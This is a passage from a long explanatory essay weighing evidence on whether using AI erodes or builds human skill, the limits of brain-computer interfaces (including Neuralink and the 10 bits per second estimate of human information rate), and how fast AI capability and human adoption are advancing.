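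*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) similarly cites a study of cancer specialists as empirical evidence that a year of AI use gradually eroded expertise. That study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), followed 42 staff at a hospital system for 12 months after their employer introduced an AI that drafts radiation treatment plans. It used interviews, workshops and 52 sessions in which staff talked through their work as they did it.

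Ehsan and colleagues found that radiation planning became 15 per cent faster with AI, but that dosimetrists, the specialists who design the plans, got less practice at planning by hand. One dosimetrist used to draft three or four candidate plans manually but now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists in the study said they had become slower at manual planning. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan from scratch, it took them longer than it used to.

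That exercise was informal and had no controlled test or comparison group. The study is therefore good evidence that specialists practiced less and worried about it, but much weaker evidence of how much skill they lost. A few staff had already found remedies. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's output and the closest won a free coffee.

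Self-reports are also limited because a person's confidence can change when their ability doesn't. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that their confidence in solving problems alone fell over six months. This could happen because their skills had faded or because they had started comparing themselves with the AI.

### The MIT essay study

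Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used electroencephalography (EEG) to record 54 people's electrical brain activity through the scalp while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated, fell as outside help increased. Romero reports that it was up to 55 per cent lower with ChatGPT than without help.

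This alone is not evidence of harm, because a person who lets a machine write the essay should be doing less mental work at that moment, just as someone on a bus uses their legs less than someone walking. The result relevant to unaided ability came from the last of four sessions spread over several months, when ChatGPT users had to write without it. Their connectivity stayed low, which the researchers described as an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

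*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the study had too few participants for the number of comparisons it made, especially in the last session. Small studies with many comparisons are more likely to produce striking differences by chance. The comment also points out that the study reports a result about quotation accuracy in opposite directions in two places, and argues that it describes its methods in too little detail for others to reproduce the analysis.

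Even if the result holds up, it may reflect a lack of practice rather than a weakened brain, because the ChatGPT users had missed three sessions of writing essays unaided. In another EEG study, of 64 design students, those who used AI tools showed higher concentration and produced more creative work than those who used conventional software. The evidence from brain recordings is too limited and mixed to show lasting change in either direction.

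### AI tutors

Some of the largest gains come from trials of purpose-built tutors. Romero describes a Harvard trial in which 194 students used an AI tutor that asked questions instead of giving answers. They learned more than twice as much as in a conventional active-learning class, and in less time. In Nigeria, a six-week after-school program for about 800 pupils produced gains that its researchers equated with 1.5 to 2 years of typical schooling. But teachers guided those sessions, and the extra lessons probably account for some of the improvement.

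A trial by Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi had human tutors supervise an AI's messages to 165 students. The tutors sent about three-quarters of the AI's drafts with little or no editing, and the students became 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on later topics. In a trial with 1,800 students, an AI coached human tutors while they taught but did not take part in the conversation with students. Students became four percentage points more likely to master a topic, or nine points if their tutor had a low rating.

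Ordinary chatbots can help people learn too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some of their 211 participants use an assistant during a study session, then tested everyone without it. Access raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The study session alone raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, so the AI added about a quarter to what students learned anyway. Some students broke the test rules, more often those who had used the AI. Without the rule-breakers, the gain is between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on who counts as one.

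*Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues, 2025) measured general thinking skills rather than knowledge of a subject. In the seven-week study, 30 young adults took standard psychological tests before and after four weeks of online exercises, which some did with ChatGPT and some without. The ChatGPT users finished several exercises faster and more accurately, but scores for problem solving and verbal comprehension did not change significantly. This is evidence against large effects, good or bad, but a sample of 30 could easily miss a modest one, and four weeks of exercises might not alter such scores whatever tools people used.

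An AI can also correct someone's beliefs without teaching them how to reach the right answer. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe false claims, but left them with no lasting improvement at spotting such claims on their own.

### Learning from superhuman game programs

Professional Go provides a longer record. AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and professionals began to study with programs of similar strength. They can't consult these programs during official games, so their moves in those games show their unaided ability. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a strong program to grade 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman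 programs appeared. Players also made more new moves, and those moves became more closely associated with good play.

Every professional could study with the programs, so there was no comparison group without access to them. Some of the gain may also come from memorizing the openings the programs play most often, which would help a player less in unfamiliar positions later in the game. But the result shows that a whole profession can keep improving at a task even when machines are far better at it.

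Chess offers a smaller and more controlled test. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas missing from human games, and chose positions that illustrated each one. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then attempted new positions based on the same ideas. All four improved. Four players are too few to show how large or lasting the benefit is, but their improvement is notable because they already knew nearly everything human teachers could offer.

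### Using AI early or late

Whether people start a task with AI or on their own also seems to matter. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) recruited 400 people online and included 393 in the analysis. Each participant played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. They could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of the time, the final third, the whole time, or not at all.

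Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for errors, made-up information and repetition. The table shows the average scores.

| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

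People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, but those given 30 minutes did better if they began without it. This reversal is statistically significant overall, although the differences between individual 30-minute scores are small enough to be due to chance.

Anchoring is a likely reason. People with continuous access and 30 minutes saw an average of 6.73 valid arguments in the chatbot's responses but used only 4.42 in their essays. Compared with the 10-minute group, they added almost no arguments of their own, whereas people without the chatbot added about two. Those who had the chatbot only at the start didn't catch up with the late group, even though both groups had 20 minutes to work without it.

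People who got access to the chatbot late wrote about as many arguments as people who never had access, but balanced them better between the two sides. Eight of the 48 first argued only against the offer, then added arguments in its favor that also appeared in the chatbot's responses.

Three of the four groups had help from the chatbot with their essays, so the essay scores alone can't show what anyone learned. A separate memory test measured learning more directly. Given 30 minutes, participants who had the chatbot throughout correctly summarized about two of the seven documents from memory, compared with three for those who never had it. Scores on a test of factual understanding differed little, so the chatbot seems to have reduced what people remembered without leaving them confused about the case.

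### When people gain and when they lose

The effect of AI on a person's abilities depends most clearly on whether they attempt the difficult part before seeing an answer. The mathematics trial supports this because the researchers, rather than the students, decided who got the tutoring version. The timing experiment also supports this when people have enough time. Zhi and colleagues cite earlier work in mathematics education in which AI explanations helped most when students had first tried the problem themselves.

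What people ask AI for also seems to matter, but the evidence for this is weaker. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers in the Trio experiment who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or higher on the quiz, while those who had it write their code scored below 40 per cent. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, and those who had the assistant write text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. The harm that Liu and colleagues found was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. It is encouraging that these studies agree, but participants in all of them chose how to use the AI. Stronger or more curious learners may ask better questions and would have done well anyway.

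Existing skill may offer some protection. The Go professionals and chess grandmasters had spent years building their own judgment before they studied a program's play. Ehsan and colleagues found that veterans seemed to know when to distrust the planning software, while less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even in complex cases. No trial has yet compared experts and beginners over the same long period of AI use, so this protective effect remains a reasonable guess.

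People can't count on noticing a loss of ability. The mathematics students didn't notice theirs, and participants in the timing experiment rated their own critical thinking about the same regardless of what access to the AI they had. Someone like the bookkeeper would do better to answer a few questions without the AI every month and record her scores. She may also need her employer's help, because an employer who pays for finished work gives her little reason to practice slowly.

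### Why long-term effects are unknown

Most of these studies were short. The engineers spent less than half an hour on their coding tasks, and the council-member exercise lasted 30 minutes at most. Contractor and Reyes followed their students for a week and Barcaui for 45 days. Bastani and colleagues measured exam results within one school term, and the colonoscopy comparison covered about six months. The longest study of current workplace AI described here, of cancer specialists, ran for a year. The Go record covers seven decades, but only the last five years or so came after AlphaGo.

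ChatGPT became public in November 2022, so nobody has used a system like it for four years yet. Long-term effects will be hard to measure even with more time, because a proper trial would need a group of people to avoid AI for decades, and those willing to do so would probably differ from everyone else. AI systems would also change during the trial, so the results would describe the effects of products that no longer existed. Comparing generations is difficult too, because schools, jobs and entertainment change at the same time. For example, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of learners practiced in a way consistent with AI help, but its field data could not establish that AI was the cause.

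Earlier technologies give some reason for calm. Gilbert points out that people once feared Google would make them stupid and television would shorten their attention spans, and he wants a good argument that this time is different. One possible argument is that search engines left people to read and judge the results, while a chatbot can do that too. In Pillay's article, Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, says companies assume that experts will be there to check the machines. She worries that there may be fewer experts later if beginners skip the effort that produces expertise. Today's senior doctors and programmers learned their jobs before these systems existed, so tests of them can't show whether the next generation will reach the same level.

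## What would a direct link between brain and machine add?

People in the studies above used AI through screens and keyboards. A brain-computer interface would replace some of that equipment with a connection to the nervous system. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, has said its long-term purpose is to let people be "symbiotic with AI", because fingers communicate too slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, call the belief behind this goal "the Musk illusion". They estimate that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second, a rate that an ordinary telephone can carry.

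This disagreement matters little to someone who can't speak or move, since any working channel is an improvement for them. It matters much more for healthy people, who would need the implant to work better than their hands, eyes and voice.

### From neurons to a command

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When someone tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, a brain area that controls movement, fire in a pattern that depends on the intended movement. The motor cortex can still produce this pattern after an injury that stops signals from reaching the muscles. An implanted BCI detects the pattern with electrodes. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* describes Neuralink's method, in which a surgical robot inserts flexible electrode threads into the brain and connects them to an implant in the skull.

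Software then reduces the recording to a set of numbers, such as how many spikes each electrode detected in the last tenth of a second. In a calibration session, the user tries to follow a moving cursor or copy a sentence. Because the task shows what the user was trying to do at each moment, the software can learn which patterns in the numbers accompany a movement to the left or a tap of the index finger. The resulting program, called a decoder, takes new brain activity, estimates the most likely intention, and sends the matching command to the computer. The user sees the cursor move and corrects its course.

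The movement a user imagines doesn't have to resemble the action it triggers. Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6* describes a man with an implant who imagines tapping his ring finger to press the square button on a PlayStation controller. The decoder detects the imagined finger movement, which engineers have assigned to that button, rather than the thought "press square". With practice, users can stop thinking about the movement. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which compiles the company's own announcements, reports that participants begin by trying to move a hand but within minutes think only about where the cursor should go.

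Speech decoders work similarly, but they have to separate the words a person is trying to say from those the person is only thinking. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the brain also activates language when someone reads silently, imagines a remark or decides not to make it. A decoder that spoke all of these words aloud would be fast, but users would find it intolerable, and it would create problems for privacy law and for people living under repressive governments. The user therefore has to select or confirm which words to speak, which takes time no matter how many electrodes the device has.

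### Why writing is harder than reading

A decoder can work with a small, noisy sample of brain activity because it only needs a signal that changes reliably with the user's intention, and the user can correct its mistakes. A device that writes information to the brain has to create activity that the brain will interpret as a particular sight, sound or idea. A pulse from an electrode tends to excite many nearby neurons, including some with unrelated functions. Nobody knows what pattern of stimulation would give a particular person knowledge of a fact such as the date of the Battle of Hastings.

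Attempts to restore sight show how difficult it is to send information into the nervous system, even when the target is well understood. In some forms of blindness, the eye's light-detecting cells die but the nerve cells behind them survive, so companies implanted electrodes in the eye to stimulate the surviving cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work, all the implanted patients remained legally blind, and the main companies went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Neuralink is developing a vision implant called Blindsight, and Musk has said that the engineering is ready, but the company is still waiting for permission to test it in people.

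Writing signals into the nervous system does work for simpler purposes. Cochlear implants help many deaf people follow speech by stimulating the hearing nerve. Jiang cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the brain gave a person sensations of touch and improved their control of a robotic arm. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which a device monitors brain signals and adjusts its pulses in real time. That treatment can greatly help a patient, but it regulates the brain's activity rather than giving the patient information.

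Writing a skill into the brain would be harder still. Jiang argues that copying a pianist's ability into someone else's brain would require fitting the copied activity to the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting errors, all of which differ from the pianist's. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning by giving better feedback, but the learner would still have to practice. Jiang's argument covers only physical skills and leaves open whether a device could write in facts or abstract ideas, which no one has done either.

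### Restored function in 2026

Neuralink implanted its first device in a person in January 2024. Two years later it had 21 participants, and by November 2026 it reported more than 30. Its trials are open in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. That month it also announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start LINK, which it describes as the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is the late-stage test that a company normally needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman notes that the implant remains experimental and that permission to run the trial is not approval of the device.

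Participants have used the implant to operate computers, play video games and control a robotic arm. According to Tesla Mag, one participant, a medical student, uses his for up to 17 hours a day. Others have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining moving their ten fingers. These figures come from the company and are maximums, not typical results.

Neuralink is also testing speech decoding. NDTV Profit's *Heartfelt Breakthrough* describes a company video from September 2026 in which a man with a speech impairment used his implant to say "I love you" to his partner. A short clip chosen by the company can't establish the system's usual speed or accuracy. Zheng and Meister cite a speech BCI from another group that decoded up to 62 words per minute.

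Other groups are working on similar devices. In the BrainGate research program, a man paralyzed by a spinal cord injury typed 22 words per minute by imagining finger taps on an ordinary keyboard layout. Live in the Future reports that 1.6 per cent of his words were wrong, and that able-bodied people of his age type about 27 words per minute on a phone. The same article says China has approved the first commercial implant that goes inside the brain. The American company Paradromics is building implants with high data rates.

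Merge Labs has a more ambitious long-term mission of "bridging biological and artificial intelligence," according to *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI's announcement that it had joined the company's first funding round. The company wants to build a product that would let anyone interact with AI. It plans to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound, which could in principle avoid placing electrodes in brain tissue. Its co-founders include several BCI researchers and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI but took part in a personal capacity. The announcement describes what investors want but reports no results that would show what the method can do.

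All the results above are about restoring function, and the gains are very large compared with what people could do after their illness or injury. But Zimmer (2024) cites a Finnish study in which 168,000 volunteers typed 51 words per minute on average. An average typist who switched to the BrainGate system, at 22 words per minute, would lose more than half their speed. Nobody has shown that an implant lets a healthy person communicate faster, let alone reason better.

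### How much of the performance comes from the brain?

Many BCIs now rely partly on AI, which makes their results harder to interpret. Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 decodes sentences from brain recordings made without surgery. It got 61 per cent of words right on average and 78 per cent for the best participant, compared with 8 per cent for other non-surgical methods. Its large language model uses the context of a sentence to fill in what the noisy recording leaves unclear. If the recording yields "I'd like a cup of" followed by an unreadable word, the model can guess "tea" from those words alone.

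A patient may want that, since people often finish one another's sentences. But the 61 per cent then measures the brain signal and the language model together. Meta also replaced hand-built methods of detecting brain events with deep learning, so we can't tell from the improvement over older systems how much the language model contributed. Running the same system on scrambled brain recordings would give a baseline, because any words it still got right would be guesses.

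The same problem arises when AI helps with movement. In a 2025 experiment, an AI "copilot" improved users' control through a BCI, but such a gain is hard to divide between the user and the AI. Suppose a person uses a robotic arm to pick one of four blocks. With the brain signal alone, she picks up the right block in only 30 per cent of attempts because the arm wobbles and misses. A copilot with a camera can grasp any block perfectly but cannot detect which one she wants, so alone it succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Together they succeed 90 per cent of the time, because she steers roughly toward a block and the AI completes the grasp.

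Adding the AI copilot raised her score by 60 points, and adding her brain signal raised the copilot's score by 65. The pair did better than either alone, which is synergy in the strict sense, because each supplied something the other lacked. If there were only one block on the table, the copilot could succeed every time without her, and a score of 90 per cent would be evidence that the robot worked well, not the BCI. An experiment therefore has to measure the copilot without a useful brain signal, on a task where the user's choice matters.

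Choosing one of four blocks takes only two bits of information, so a BCI with a capable AI attached can do impressive things with a very slow signal. OpenAI says that future interfaces will need AI that can interpret intent from limited and noisy signals. Angle objects in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that letting a copilot take over most of a movement makes users lose their sense of being in control. Angle writes for Paradromics, which would benefit from demand for faster implants. But the objection is reasonable, since a paralyzed golfer might not enjoy telling a robot to play golf for him.

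### Ten bits per second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits can pick out one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely possibilities. To calculate someone's rate, Zheng and Meister count the different things the person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist presses a key.

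Their main example is a skilled typist who produces 120 words per minute, or two words per second. English words average about five characters, which gives ten keystrokes per second. Each keystroke carries much less information than the number of keys suggests, because English is so predictable. After "predictabl", hardly anyone needs to see the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English text contains about one bit per character, so the typist's rate is

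2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists do rely on this predictability, since they slow down sharply when they have to type random characters.

To test whether the fingers are the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked at people who inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so one record-holder who inspected his for about 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, while his hands did little. In another contest, a competitor memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. The world record for memorizing random ones and zeros is about 5 bits per second.

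The eye takes in far more than this. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-detecting cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain therefore uses roughly one bit in every hundred million that its senses could supply, and Zheng and Meister don't know why it uses so few.

The next table compares human rates from Zheng and Meister with BCI rates. The BCI rates are reported speeds converted to bits per second at the same one bit per character.

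| Activity | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Reading English | not given | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | not given | 39 |
| English narration | 160 words/min | 13 |
| Skilled typing | 120 words/min | 10 |
| BCI decoding attempted speech | 62 words/min | 5.2 |
| Neuralink finger typing | up to 40 words/min | 3.3 |
| BrainGate finger typing | 22 words/min | 1.8 |
| BCI decoding imagined handwriting | 90 characters/min | 1.5 |

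Neuralink's best-known speed figures are for moving a cursor, and they look much higher. The company says that an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, that several participants have reached this range, and that one passed 10 in his first week. But cursor tests usually count information differently. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* gives a formula of this kind:

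bit rate = log₂(*N*) × (*S* − *F*) / *T*,

where *N* is the number of targets on the screen, *S* and *F* are the numbers of successful and failed selections, and *T* is the time in seconds. The rate counts as zero if failures outnumber successes. With 1,024 targets, one correct click per second and no errors gives 10 bits per second.

This formula treats every target as equally likely, whereas Zheng and Meister count few bits for predictable letters. Someone who types 40 words per minute without errors on a 30-key keyboard makes 3.3 selections per second, each worth log₂(30), or 4.9 bits. The cursor formula gives this typing about 16 bits per second, compared with 3.3 in the table.

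In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the mouse's rate ranged from 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second, while the BCI's was below 0.5. Neuralink's results are far better than that BCI's, and if its participants took the same test as the mouse users, they have nearly matched a mouse. They have not shown that they can exceed the rate at which people speak.

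### Objections to the estimate

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Discussing a contract with an AI is a conscious task, so his objection doesn't apply to it. A BCI could use unconscious signals to steer an artificial leg, for example, but they wouldn't help the user understand the contract.

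The figure of 10 bits per second is also approximate. Zheng and Meister's list of human activities ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorizing digits to as much as 50 for recognizing objects. The two speech figures in the table differ threefold, apparently because researchers estimated the information in different ways. Angle uses a range of 10 to 50. But even 50 bits per second is far below the speed of the slowest home internet connection, so this uncertainty does little to support the idea of a vast hidden stream of thought.

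Another objection is that every measurement ultimately relies on physical action. Jiang accepts that there may be a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that these tests can't detect, and says its size is an open question. The blindfolded cube-solver is some evidence against it, because he took in the cube about as fast as a typist types. But he also had to memorize the cube, so his inspection time doesn't measure perception alone.

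People often feel sure that they think faster than they can speak. Zheng and Meister compare this to the feeling of seeing a whole room in sharp detail. People see fine detail only near the center of their gaze, but the rest of the room seems sharp because they can look at any part of it. Similarly, someone who could have any of a thousand thoughts in the next second may feel as though all of them were already there.

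Angle mainly objects that the estimate measures decisions and misses experience. He imagines a carnival game in which a player sees a picture of an animal and throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. Each decision carries one bit. But the player also aims, jumps and feels the ball leave his hands, and a blind, paralyzed player who heard "It's a cat" and answered "Left" would miss all the fun. The example is a good argument for giving patients richer devices but a weak one for expecting healthy people to become smarter, since they already have these experiences.

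An implant may need to record brain activity in detail even if its user makes decisions slowly. Angle compares a brain-computer interface to a speed camera, which needs a detailed photograph to read a license plate even though the plate contains only a few characters. Jiang agrees that better recordings can reduce errors and make a device more reliable. These are good reasons to add electrodes even if the user's output is never faster than speech.

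### What a faster channel would save

Suppose a lawyer working with a chatbot spends 10 minutes of each hour typing, 20 reading its replies and 30 thinking. An implant that made typing instantaneous would cut the hour to 50 minutes, so she could do 20 per cent more work in a day. That gain would be useful, but many lawyers would hesitate to have brain surgery for it. To save more time, the implant would also have to help her understand the replies or think faster, which existing implants do not do.

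Even the 10 minutes may be an overestimate, because, as Jiang notes, a short remark can convey a rich idea between people who know the same language and have talked before. An AI with the lawyer's files and previous letters could infer a lot from "same terms as last time, but shorter". At 10 bits per second, a person can choose among about a billion equally likely options in three seconds. As AI systems become better at using context, people have less need for a faster way to instruct them.

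### Bostrom's four doubts

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought BCIs were unlikely to produce an intellect far beyond any human's. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists three of his reasons: implants carry serious health risks, existing ways of getting information in and out of the brain are hard to beat, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. It also gives his reason for doubting that anyone could "download" knowledge from one brain to another, which is that each brain represents concepts in its own way, without a standard format.

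The evidence on medical risk has improved since 2014 but is still thin. The electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient partly pulled out of place, and the company says that later fixes improved the signal for 18 of the next 20 participants. It also says that none of these 21 people had a serious adverse event related to the device, but in a group that small the true rate could still be as high as about 13 per cent. A patient who can't move might accept that risk, but a healthy office worker probably shouldn't. Merge Labs' approach could change that judgement if it worked without damaging tissue, which the company has yet to show.

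Bostrom's second doubt has held up well. Twelve years later, the fastest BCIs in the table are still slower than speech, and people can speak to an AI for free. The best reply is that an implant could be useful without being faster than speech. It might be silent, leave the hands free, or predict what someone wants before they finish saying it. Most people would find these convenient, but they would not make anyone superintelligent.

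Most of the support for the idea of bottlenecks elsewhere in the brain comes from Zheng and Meister, who wrote a decade after Bostrom. They point out that people at a party follow only one conversation at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit, though he added that nobody really knows why it exists. A possible clue comes from Jiang, who notes that mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in size but their main rhythms have stayed at similar frequencies, perhaps because brains evolved to keep time with muscles. If so, thinking many times faster would require changes throughout the brain. This explanation is a guess about evolution, and it doesn't rule out smaller gains.

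Machine learning might help most with the lack of a shared format, because software can learn to translate one brain's code into another's. The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company adapted a decoder trained on one participant to another, leaving 99 per cent of its settings unchanged, and that it outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. This suggests that the two brains' signals for moving a cursor have much in common after a small adjustment. However, moving a cursor is a simple task that everybody learns in a similar way, and ideas such as "justice" or "a fair price for a used car" may vary much more from person to person. The experiment also involved only reading signals from the brain, while translating a concept into another brain would require writing it there.

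### Adding computation instead of a faster channel

Some advocates of enhancement accept that a faster channel wouldn't help much, and propose increasing the brain's capacity to think instead. In one such proposal, published online in 2026, an implant would connect the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to simulated neurons running on a computer. An AI would learn to send the signals that the person's brain would have received if it had grown many more neurons. If the plan worked, the simulated neurons would take part in the person's thinking.

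The case for simulating extra neurons in software is mostly practical. Genetic changes that multiplied a person's neurons would be very hard to make safely, and living tissue grafted onto the brain might cause seizures. Engineers could add simulated neurons gradually and remove them if something went wrong, although the person's brain might have adapted to them by then. Simulated neurons could also respond to the brain's activity within milliseconds or minutes, and this quick feedback could be used to improve them. An AI that tried to predict what someone would conclude after a century of thought, by contrast, would have almost no examples to learn from.

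This proposal partly answers two of Bostrom's doubts. It doesn't depend on the speed of speech or typing, and it doesn't need a standard format, because the simulated neurons would learn the codes of one particular brain. But it requires writing signals into the brain at a much finer level than any existing implant can. It also depends on knowing the rule by which neurons change when they learn. Neuroscientists haven't agreed on that rule, and the proposal's advocates admit that the wrong one would not produce a smarter person.

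Adding neurons might not remove the bottleneck either. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, about as much as a person's entire behavior conveys. The brain has tens of billions of neurons, so a shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be why people think slowly. Advocates could fairly reply that this rate measures how fast people make choices, not how good the choices are. A grandmaster and a beginner both consider one chess move at a time, but the grandmaster considers better moves. Extra computation might similarly improve people's thoughts without increasing how many they have.

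No one has tested this in a person. Nearly all the money for BCIs goes to medical devices, so the first evidence would probably have to come from patients who already have implants for other reasons. They could solve problems with the simulated neurons switched on or off, without knowing which. They should also try the same problems with an AI on an ordinary screen, because a healthy person deciding whether to have surgery already has that option.

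## How fast could enhancement proceed?

The speed of enhancement depends on how fast AI improves, how fast people and institutions learn to use it, and how fast surgery or genetics can change bodies. A developer can replace a chatbot with a better one overnight, which gives all its users better help, but people need time to find out what a new tool is good for. Changing a brain takes longer than replacing a chatbot, because a new implant needs trials and surgery, and a genetically enhanced child has to grow up.

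### How fast AI improves

The most widely quoted measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a large set of tasks and records how long each task takes. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50 per cent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty rather than the AI's working time. An AI with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, but when it succeeds it usually finishes much sooner.

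*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 revision of its tasks, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is fairly reliable. METR treated the average human time for each task as exact, so *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. No version changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a plausible error in the human times could make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. In May 2026 METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

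A bigger limitation is that most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether the AI has succeeded. The people who set the human times were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project might have been much faster. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when AI models designed new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

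AI companies' records of their own work show shorter horizons than benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a stricter standard of 80 per cent success and estimates horizons of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's work and nine in Google's. Benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long.

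A short horizon can still grow quickly. OpenAI's 46 per cent in October was double the 23 per cent it estimated for March. But the same critique found that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicted. The choice of success rate matters because a researcher who has to check everything anyway may welcome an agent that succeeds half the time, while someone who wants to leave an agent unattended overnight needs one that rarely fails.

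These figures all describe AI working alone, so they don't measure how quickly people improve when they use it. People's performance with AI can rise more slowly than the AI's own, as it did for the kidney specialists who rejected many of GPT-5's correct diagnoses.

### How fast people learn to use it

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review and add to the product. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

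The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the company issued the order. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, kept growing with practice, and doubled after roughly nine months of use. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Junior and senior staff had similar gains, but there was almost no gain in work on the company's oldest code.

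Some of the apparent learning may be due to improvements in the AI. Two models that programmers regarded as large advances came out during the study, and the company's records don't show who used which model when. Strict controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month reduced the estimated gain from 100 per cent to 50. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so He and colleagues can't give an exact figure for the effect of AI.

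Even so, if the tools' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows almost fivefold in the nine months a developer spends getting used to the first version. Some habits, such as describing tasks clearly, will carry over to the next version, but others will be obsolete. For example, a developer who once learned that the AI couldn't do something may not think to try again.

Institutions also have to reorganize work around the tool. At this company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment while automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which is reassuring, though that measure excludes faults nobody had found yet. He and colleagues compare this with firms' adoption of computers between the 1970s and 1990s, which raised productivity only where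 firms also changed how people worked. Since this company was unusually keen on AI and willing to pay for it, most others will probably take longer.

### How fast bodies can change

Neuralink took almost three years to get from its first human implant to a late-stage trial, and that trial is only for patients. Once the electrodes are in place, the company can improve the decoding software as quickly as any other program, so someone with an implant would get software improvements while waiting years for better hardware.

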